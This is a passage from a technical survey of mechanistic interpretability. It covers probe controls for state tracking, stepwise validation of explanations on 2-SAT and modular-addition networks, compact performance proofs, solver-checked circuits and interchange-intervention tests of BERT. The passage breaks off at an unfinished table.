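The associative algorithm also has theoretical support. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks that join adjacent pairs at each layer, so combining k elements takes about log k layers. The construction doesn't show that training finds such a network. Frequent feedback during training may be important, because both Li's and He's networks received the correct result at every position. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) instead turned the task into program transcripts in which print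 statements reveal the state between operations, and trained networks to predict the next token. Transformers failed at this, but some linear recurrent networks, which are relatives of the LSTM, succeeded.

Reordering five objects may also be a poor guide to everyday tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places it in the hardest class of state-tracking problems and suggests that easier classes may better represent real tasks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing language models, without further training, on stories in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model has to complete with the box's contents.

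At the last word of the story, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with an accuracy near 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 0.3, so the model had not built a representation of all the boxes as it read. Earlier contents of the queried box were also no easier to decode from earlier layers, so there was no sign of step-by-step updating across layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once the question is clear. They suspect that their result differs from Li's because the stories name each object that moves. This shortcut leads to predictable errors because the model marks a removed object as unlikely to be in any box.

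### Does the probe read the state or work it out?

A high probe score can mean either that the activations contain the current order of the objects or that they contain only a list of the rearrangements, which the probe has learned to carry out. This problem is more serious when larger probes are the main evidence, because linear probes can do little computation of this kind and prefix patching needs no probe.

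Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a control for it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. The training set had 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, each preceded by five pairs of grids showing the situation before and after the program runs. The model had 350 million parameters and was trained only to predict the next token. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

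The training text doesn't include the grids between the start and end of a program. As the model chose each instruction, Jin and Rinard saved its activations, averaged over the layers into one list of 1,024 numbers. They also ran the program up to that instruction and saved the resulting grid, which gave them a program trace aligned with the activation trace. They then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a small network with two hidden layers.

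For the control, they kept the activations and the program text but changed what the instructions mean. They reran every program under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting traces. If the activations held only the starting grid and a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. Giving the probe random labels, a common control, would not test this, because random labels don't follow from the instructions.

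One version exchanged left and right turns. The other changed every instruction, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" and "put marker" turned it left, and "turn left" and "pick marker" turned it right. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Normally, the robot ends one square to the east, facing east. With left and right exchanged, it ends one square to the west, facing west. With every instruction changed, it ends one square to the north, facing west.

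| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right exchanged | Every instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in every case, which is evidence against the model holding only a bare list of instructions. A raw score means little on its own, since the largest probe reached 76.1% for a language the model had never encountered. The probes also worked on grids after one to five instructions. The training text never showed a grid that early in a program, because every training program had at least six instructions, so the model was not simply recalling grids from training.

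### Better controls, and what they leave out

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) later identified two faults in their own control. The model had seen the final grids, so its activations could reveal something about the original meanings. The version with every instruction changed may also have been harder to learn, because instructions that only handled markers now turned the robot. A fair alternative language must be at least as easy for a model and probe to learn as the original.

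The improved experiment used random programs, hid the final grids and permuted only the two turns and the forward move. The original meaning still had the advantage. With probes of one and two hidden layers, the gap was about 12 and 15 percentage points for states at program lengths that the training text covers, and about 4 and 7 points at other lengths. But the raw scores were higher at the other lengths, at about 52% and 58%, compared with 48% and 51% at covered lengths. A researcher who looked only at raw scores would have wrongly concluded that the model represents states at the other lengths better.

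This time, exchanging only left and right made no measurable difference. Jin and Rinard explain that the robot's new path is usually a mirror image of the old one, so either set of answers is easy to derive from the other. In their first study, the gap for this exchange also shrank to less than half a point when they blanked out the final grids, so the visible grids had probably caused much of the original gap.

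*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) applies the idea to behaviour by giving a language model unchanged programs with altered rules for what the symbols mean, then testing whether the model's reasoning follows those rules. Such controls require a task with exact rules, but other tasks allow simpler baselines. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained probes to find which of 25 words a prompt had paired with a given name. Only six of the words appeared in each prompt, so a probe that detected only which words were present could guess correctly one time in six. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the probe's score was 9.6 times the rate for guessing among all 25 words but only 2.3 times the rate for guessing among the six.

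Researchers have since applied probes to practical systems. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes can predict from a coding agent's activations whether its current program compiles and passes its tests, and that the probes also work on programming problems from other datasets. In one benchmark, more than 92% of the programs compiled, so accuracy at predicting compilation is weak evidence by itself.

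Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. Digit D is the remainder when N/B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. At the position of D, a linear probe recovered B^D almost perfectly and N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The same regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for N/B^D, but untrained networks also gave high scores for some of these quantities.

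Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with values from another input. If the output positions were getting N/B^D from there, values from an input with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but they never did. When only D differed, the network gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore taking only the digit position, D, from there, although the probe could decode N/B^D in the same place.

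## Boolean satisfiability and modular addition: checking an explanation step by step

An explanation can pass both decoding and replacement tests at one layer and still fail at the next. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore apply both tests at every step. They treat the network and its explanation as two programs and divide them into the same number of steps. The network's steps work on activations, and the explanation's on symbols, such as a list of true-or-false values.

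Two maps connect the programs after each step i. The state map αᵢ turns activations into symbols, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations that the rest of the network can process. For example, we wrote (0,0) for a matching pair in the two-pair network.

The maps come from program analysis. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of running a program on simplified values. For example, an analyser might keep only the sign of each number. A positive number times a negative one is always negative, so the analyser can prove that such a product never exceeds zero without trying specific numbers. For the sum of a positive and a negative number, it records "unknown". Its results can be imprecise, but they are never wrong. Palumbo and colleagues have a weaker requirement, because they allow their explanation to disagree with the network on a small share ε of inputs.

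### The four conditions

For an input x, let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations and Hᵢ(x) the explanation's symbols after i steps. Let hᵢ be the explanation's step i on its own, Rᵢ the part of the network after step i, and T(x) the network's final answer. Each equation below must hold at every step for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| Condition | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) | The explanation, run from the start, reaches the state that we read from the network |
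| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | One step of the explanation, started from the network's previous state, reaches the network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) = T(x) | The explanation can replace the first i steps of the network without changing the answer |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) = T(x) | The explanation can replace step i alone without changing the answer |

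A researcher can test the equivalence conditions using only recorded activations, but testing replaceability requires restarting the network from activations supplied by the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues consider both tests necessary. They object that interchange interventions, the usual test of causal abstraction, compare final outputs without checking the intermediate states directly.

Meeting the conditions shows little if the maps can do the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. Suppose the network stores 1/x where the explanation has x. A map that takes reciprocals makes the two match perfectly. A linear map cannot, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at no more than two points. Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice of maps to the analyst, so a reader has to judge the maps along with the scores.

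### How errors add up

Suppose an explanation has ten steps, and each disagrees with the network on at most 5% of inputs when it starts from the network's own state. That satisfies component equivalence with ε = 0.05. The whole chain agrees after a step if it agreed before the step and the step itself agrees. In the worst case, every step fails on a different 5% of inputs and no later step corrects the errors, so the chain disagrees on 50%. With twenty steps, this union bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any agreement. If the failures were independent, ten steps would still disagree on about 40% of inputs.

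Replaceability lacks even this weak guarantee. A replaced state can differ from the network's own state and still lead to the right answer. The test of the next step starts from the network's own state, so it doesn't check what the explanation would do with the replaced one. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound only by assuming that every step of the network is reversible and that γᵢ exactly undoes αᵢ.

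### A network that tests logical formulas

The main example is the 2-SAT problem. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two literals, which are variables or their negations. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. For example, (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because it holds when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false.

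Palumbo and colleagues generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. They trained a two-layer transformer on 60% of them. The model reads a formula as text and predicts a letter for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" after the final colon. It classified 99.76% of the remaining formulas correctly.

The first layer appears to parse the text into clauses. At the position of each clause's second literal, attention goes mostly to the clause's first and second literals. Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights that, for any formula, most of this attention stays within the clause. The first clause is an exception, but the rest of its attention goes to an opening parenthesis, which carries no information. The second layer then reads mainly from the ten second-literal positions.

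Palumbo and colleagues could not tell from attention patterns what the second layer does with the clauses, so they examined its 512 hidden neurons. Only 34 of them noticeably affect the answer, and all of those push it towards "satisfiable". The five variables have 32 possible assignments, and the neurons tend to respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. This suggests that the network checks the assignments and answers "satisfiable" if any of them works.

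To describe each neuron exactly, Palumbo and colleagues used decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions learned from data. Each question is whether a given assignment satisfies the formula, and the tree predicts from the answers whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. TTFFF denotes the assignment that makes x₀ and x₁ true and the other three variables false. According to the trees, neuron 41 is active whenever FFFFF satisfies the formula, and neuron 36 is active when TTFFF satisfies it and FTFTF does not. The researchers also tried plain lists, in which a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula.

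The full explanation has three steps: parse the clauses, work out which of the 34 neurons are active, and answer "satisfiable" if at least one is. The maps between the steps are as follows:

- After parsing, α₁ compares the activations at each clause's position with a typical set of activations for every possible clause and picks the closest. The map γ₁ writes in those typical activations and uses average values at all other positions.
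- After evaluation, α₂ records whether each of the 34 activations exceeds 0.5. The map γ₂ sets active neurons to 2 and all others to 0.

### The measured errors

Palumbo and colleagues tested the conditions on formulas they had kept out of the analysis. Every ε they report is the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion from a count. With 80,000 test formulas, this upper end is at most about 0.3 percentage points above the observed rate.

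| Condition | Parse | Evaluate (trees) | Evaluate (lists) | Answer (trees) | Answer (lists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

Parsing produced no disagreements in 80,000 trials, and the 0.004% is the upper limit that this result gives, about 3/80,000. These comparisons treat "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order of the literals had to match, the error would be 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer.

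The explanation is weakest at the evaluation step. The test is strict, since one wrong value among the 34 counts as a disagreement, but the trees still fail to match the network's state on up to 18.2% of formulas. The definition requires all four conditions to hold at every step, so the ε of the whole explanation is also 18.2%, or 30.9% with the plain lists.

Yet the lists give better final answers than the trees. For example, if only TTFFF and FTFTF satisfy a formula, the tree for neuron 36 leaves it inactive because FTFTF satisfies the formula. Neuron 150 has the reverse rule, so it is inactive because TTFFF does. No other tree responds to either assignment, so the explanation wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. The lists have no negative conditions and classify it correctly. They activate too many neurons, but never for an unsatisfiable formula, so the extra activity doesn't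 make the answer wrong.

The network is right on 99.76% of formulas, so any correct method of solving 2-SAT would disagree with its answers on only about 0.24%. The low errors for the final answer are therefore poor evidence for this particular algorithm, and the evidence that the network tries assignments has to come from the intermediate states.

The results also depend on γ₂, in which Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2, a value at which one neuron alone can decide the answer. When they used 0.5, the threshold in α₂, replacing the first two steps changed the answer on up to 24.9% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the lists. The network often reaches "satisfiable" only through the combined activation of several moderately active neurons. "At least one neuron is active" simplifies that sum, and it passes the replaceability tests only with the larger value.

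### Leaving out the chain-level conditions

To find out what the two prefix conditions add, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the explanation by replacing each parsed clause with a random clause 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affects almost 10% of formulas.

| Condition | Evaluate, original | Evaluate, damaged | Answer, original | Answer, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 18.2% | 21.2% | 1.28% | 3.15% |
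| Component equivalence | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 1.28% | 3.12% | 1.28% | 3.18% |
| Component replaceability | 1.28% | 1.28% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The component conditions detected the fault at the parsing step, where their errors rose to 9.4% and 5.8%. Their results for the later steps did not change, because each of those tests starts from the network's own undamaged state. Only the prefix conditions showed that the fault more than doubled the error in the final answer.

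Leaving out the prefix conditions can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Adding up the component errors of the damaged version gives a worst case of about 28%, but the measured error at the end is 3.15%. The last step checks whether any neuron is active, and one wrong value among 34 rarely changes the result. A researcher with only the component results could not tell whether the true error was closer to 3% or 28%.

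### Adding on a circle

Palumbo and colleagues also tested one of the best-known explanations of a trained network, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

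According to their explanation, the network turns numbers into angles, as on a clock with 113 hours. It uses five speeds of rotation, w = 2πk/113 with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and takes three steps:

- It represents a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
- It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the five speeds, and chooses the highest.

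Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single speed, the best wrong answer would score only about 0.0015 less. With five speeds, the cosines all peak together only at the correct answer, so the margin is larger.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. The weights and activations vary periodically with the inputs, mostly at these speeds. The weights from the 512 neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, one cosine and one sine for each speed. Along the ten matching directions in the neurons' activations, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Replacing each of 433 neurons with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single speed raised the network's error measure by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions made the network worse than uniform guessing.

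These tests resemble what Palumbo and colleagues call component equivalence and component replaceability. Palumbo and colleagues also did two tests that Nanda and colleagues had not done. They ran the explanation from the start and compared its states with the network's, and they replaced a whole series of steps at once. Both tests used linear maps learned from the training pairs. They found no disagreement on any condition among the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set, which gives an ε of 0.000335.

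But this perfect score depends on which states count as equal. Sines and cosines are continuous, so two states would almost never match exactly. Palumbo and colleagues treated two states after the summed-angle step as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the network and on the rest of the explanation. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, both equivalence conditions failed with an ε of 1, the worst possible score.

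That failure is less serious than it sounds, because even when a cosine accounts for 95% of the variation in a reading, the typical error is about 0.16, and ten such readings will hardly ever all round to the same decimals. Still, the looser definition makes the equivalence test at this step partly a second test of the output. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the explanation can replace the network's steps, but it supports only an approximate match between the internal values.

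*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the neurons compute but not how they compute it, and explains how, with a formal proof. Nanda and colleagues obtained broadly similar results for networks of other sizes and for other primes. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

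### Proving how well a network performs

A sampled error rate holds only for inputs like those in the sample, and only with a stated confidence. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the transformer usually outputs the largest number.

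There are almost 17 million possible inputs, and running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. Suppose the input is 5, 9, 30, 12. The largest number is 30, and the network gives its answer at the last position, which holds 12. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on this input if it is right on all the simpler inputs containing only 30, 12 and at most one of the other numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes far less work.

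They wrote 102 such proof strategies and ran each on all 151 networks. A proof has to assume the worst possible values for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Other tests are more lenient. Causal scrubbing, for example, fills the unexplained parts with values from randomly chosen inputs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
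| Check only the simpler inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to larger numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and of the direct path around it | about 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The guarantees are valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation only lowers the guaranteed figure. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using the figure to grade explanations. Some of their proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern in which attention rises with the size of the number. The more closely a network's scores match that pattern, the higher the guarantee tends to be, even among proofs of the same length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the same idea to choose between explanations of one kind of network. The explanation it favours leads to shorter proofs and higher guarantees.

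Errors add up in proofs as well. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Replacing each table with a simplified version causes only a small error in practice, but a proof has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up, in which case a better explanation would not help. People have also had to write these proofs by hand so far, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models.

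### Circuits that a solver can check

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample. The solver tests statements about a circuit, the part of a network that remains after a researcher deletes most of its connections. In one task, the circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The solver checks whether the circuit agrees with a simple program on every listed input and whether irrelevant changes to the input make no difference. It also checks whether each remaining connection matters for at least one input, and whether small disturbances of the final activations never change the answer.

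In a network with about 8,000 parameters, circuits for quotation marks and for brackets passed all four checks on 128 inputs each. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani first looked for circuits in the usual way and tested them on new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Later searches with more prompts found a quotation-mark circuit that was right on 511 of 512 and a bracket circuit that was right on all 512 but needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

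Even a short program offered as an explanation can match every example tested and still be wrong. In another of Somani's experiments, a proposed program for quotation marks agreed with every example in a data set. The solver then found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program gave the wrong kind of closing mark.

Somani eventually built a circuit that the solver could check. To do this, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, and replaced an attention head with a short program that selects which earlier token to read, then adjusted only the weights that carry the program's result to the rest of the model. The final circuit has three connections and passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Running the circuit would show that its answers are right on those prompts, but the solver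 also covers the infinitely many small disturbances.

The proof applies to the rebuilt model, and Somani does not claim that the original attention heads worked like the program. The model also has ways to do the task without the circuit. Before any replacement, removing the two attention heads Somani had selected left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because other parts of the model could do the same job. Palumbo and colleagues warn that in networks with such parallel parts, a wrong explanation of one part can pass a replacement test because another part compensates for the error.

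*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. Somani's guarantee covers only the listed prompts, and the solver found a short unlisted input on which the circuit fails.

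## Logical inference in BERT: swapping recorded activations between runs

The tests in the previous section worked best on small networks, and most of them required a lot of manual analysis. Swapping activations between runs is easier to apply to a larger network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made such swaps a general test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Its main case was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

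### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers and always gets the total right. One possible explanation is an algorithm that adds the first two numbers to get S, stores the third in a variable W, and then adds S and W. Some of the same researchers work through one test of this explanation in a post for Stanford AI Lab.

The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). S, the sum of the first two numbers, is 4 on the base and 9 on the source, and the totals are 9 and 15. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to 9, the third number, W, is still 5, so the output should be 14. We then run the network on the base and replace the activation of the hidden neuron we think holds S with the one recorded on the source. An output of 14 is evidence for the explanation.

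An output of 14 differs from the totals for both inputs and from the predictions of other hypotheses. If the neuron held only the first number, the swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it held the full total, the output would be 15. If the rest of the network did not use the neuron, the output would stay at 9. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The explanation has to predict the output for every pair, and for the matching swaps of W.

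A probe can't replace this test, for the same reason as with the rival circuit in the first section. Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe an adding network with three hidden neurons, which hold the sum of the first two numbers (S), the sum of all three, and the last number (W). For the input (1, 3, 5), these values are 4, 9 and 5. A probe can read S and W without error, but the output copies the second neuron, so changing the first neuron from 4 to 9 leaves the output at 9.

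### The formal condition

The general condition uses the state map, written τ, and a second map, ω, which turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require that, for every intervention i that ω can translate:

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

In the example, i gives the network the input (1, 3, 5) and sets one neuron to 9. Translating the resulting activations should give S = 9, W = 5 and an output of 14. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm, ω(i), supplies the same input and sets S to 9, which produces the same three values. Supplying an input and changing nothing else also counts as an intervention, so the condition also requires the two systems to agree on ordinary runs.

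Constructive abstraction also requires the state map to compute each of the algorithm's variables only from that variable's own group of neurons, with no neuron in more than one group. This excludes the misleading state map for the rival circuit in the first section, because that map used D1 to compute both B1 and B2.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such map: dropping neurons, joining neurons into one variable, and treating different values as the same. In the two-pair network from the first section, we drop the second hidden layer, join h1 and h2, and treat every case in which they are equal as "match". The algorithm can also have far fewer connections than the network. For example, the neuron for S may receive input from the third number, as long as this doesn't change the neuron's role.

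The researcher doesn't have to write out the whole map, only choose the groups and say how inputs and outputs correspond. The researcher then runs both systems on every input and pairs each recorded activation with the value of the algorithm's variable on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, the explanation fails. Otherwise, the intermediate states match on ordinary runs because the researcher paired them that way, so only the swaps can provide evidence for the explanation.

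This method leaves the map undefined for activations that no input produces. If the neuron for S never takes the value 9.5 on a real input, the test doesn't cover what the network would do with 9.5. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats what swaps can establish as a separate, weaker relation, called interchange abstraction.

### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention accuracy to measure how close they come. This is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a given variable, it covers all ordered pairs of base and source, or a random sample when there are too many to test.

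The example network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden neurons and outputs "true" when their values add up to more than 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

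All four outputs are correct. The candidate explanation is that each neuron represents one input. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first neuron gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs "true". But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each neuron) produce a mismatch like this, so the score is 81.25%.

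That figure overstates how well the explanation fits the network. Only eight of the 32 swaps should change the answer, and the network gets four of those right: it passes all four that should turn "true" into "false" and fails all four that should turn "false" into "true". The same network and explanation can therefore score 81%, 50%, 100% or 0%, depending on which swaps we count. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then adjusted the network's weights once, using one of the failed swaps as a training example, and the score rose to 100%.

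### Sentences with "every", "some" and "no"

Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied BERT using MQNLI, a set of artificial sentence pairs. The network must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, and may also contain adjectives, an adverb and a negation. The subject and object each begin with "every", "not every", "some" or "no". Two different nouns in the same position always count as unrelated, so the difficulty lies in the logic, not the vocabulary.

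The candidate explanation is the algorithm that labelled the data. It compares the two sentences word by word and combines the results in a tree. One node holds the relation between the two object noun phrases, for example, that "stale bread" entails "bread". A higher node combines this relation with the verbs and the object's quantifiers, and the top node gives the relation between the whole sentences.

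Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM on 500,000 sentence pairs from the hardest version of the task, in which the training examples contain only the minimum that a simple symbolic program would need to solve the rest. Both models learned more than 99% of the training examples, but BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right and the LSTM 46.3%. An earlier network with the shape of the tree built into it had reached 80.2%. BERT might have done so well because it had learned something like the tree by itself.

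Besides complete sentences, BERT's training included separate examples with the correct relation for each pair of phrases in the tree. Without these separate examples, its accuracy on the test examples fell to 54.5%. The training therefore taught BERT the relations at every node, but it didn't specify where to compute them or whether to use them on complete sentences.

### Searching BERT for the nodes of the tree

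Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested one node at a time, reducing the algorithm to a version with a single intermediate variable, the relation at that node. They looked for a cell in BERT's grid of layers and token positions that behaved like this variable. There were too many locations to test them all, so they used only the positions of the relevant words and a few special marker tokens, in the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers. With 14 nodes, this made 154 experiments, which averaged 1.15 hours each.

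Suppose the base pair is "some baker eats some stale bread" and "some baker eats some bread", where the first sentence entails the second. In the source pair, the first sentence mentions "bread" and the second "stale bread", so the relation between the objects is reversed. If we copy only that relation into the base, the algorithm's answer changes to "neutral", because eating some bread doesn't imply eating stale bread. If a cell in BERT holds this relation, swapping its activations should also change BERT's answer to "neutral".

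For each experiment, Geiger, Lu and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried swaps between all million ordered pairs. They didn't expect every swap to succeed at any location, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded. They drew a graph with the examples as points and connected two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. They measured partial success by the size of the largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to each other) that contained at least one swap that should change the answer.

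For almost every node, some location in BERT had a clique covering a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. The LSTM's cliques were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence. Swaps had notable success at only a few locations, whereas probes could decode the same relation from nearly every location tested.

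Within its clique, a location plays the role that the algorithm gives the variable. This is weaker than showing that BERT runs the tree. Each experiment concerned one node, so none tested whether BERT uses the relation at a lower node to compute the relation at the next node up. The cliques for different nodes may also contain different sentences. And a clique needs only one swap that should change the answer, so its size doesn't show how many of its swaps were informative.

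Geiger, Wu and colleagues later trained BERT on the same task both to answer correctly and to match the algorithm's answers when activations are swapped. They assigned the algorithm's node that compares the two verb phrases, including their objects, to a fixed location in BERT. When that location was in layer 6 or above, both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy were close to 100%. For comparison, they trained another BERT on extra sentence pairs made by exchanging the same phrases between examples. It also answered almost perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. A network can therefore learn this task without having the algorithm's variable at the chosen location.

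### What a partial score averages over

Interchange intervention accuracy has since become the usual measure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it in general as an average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. If each swap used the same input as both base and source, for example, the score would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

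The choice of inputs can change the result greatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. They kept certain digits out of certain positions during training. The network's interchange intervention accuracy was 88.8% on grids like those in training, but 20.6% on grids with the missing combinations. The network also got every answer wrong on the latter grids, so an explanation that gives correct answers could hardly have fitted it there.

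A middling score can also be the average of two very different groups of inputs. To separate such groups, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of cliques in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, but required at least 98% of the pairs in a group, rather than all of them, to pass in both directions. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found an early location that seemed to hold the final answer, with a score of about 78%. In the group where the swaps worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the final answer was the same as C. The location was tracking C, and the explanation needed a separate variable for "A and B".

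Li, Tan and colleagues also studied the model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts with ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The candidate explanation was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then looks up what is there. Only 24% of pairs of prompts passed the swaps in both directions. But the explanation worked well for questions about the first three statements and the last one, and failed mainly for those in the middle. When they used this pattern to select new prompts, 90% of the swaps among them succeeded.

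High scores within a group still need checking. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Tan and colleagues looked for a part of the activations that represents the language spoken in a city. The score was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so swapping activations that have no influence on the answer would also score well. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore conclude that this part of the activations does not represent language in general.

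### Error bars for swap scores

Most studies report a single score without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates confidence bounds for such scores and shows how much they depend on the kind of swap. In the main experiment, the explanation is a smaller version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a hidden layer reduced from 512 neurons. In each trial, each remaining neuron has a fixed chance of receiving its value from another image in both networks. The score is the share of trials in which the two networks then predict the same digit.

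| How the layer was reduced | Neurons left | Score, 10% chance of a swap | Score, 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
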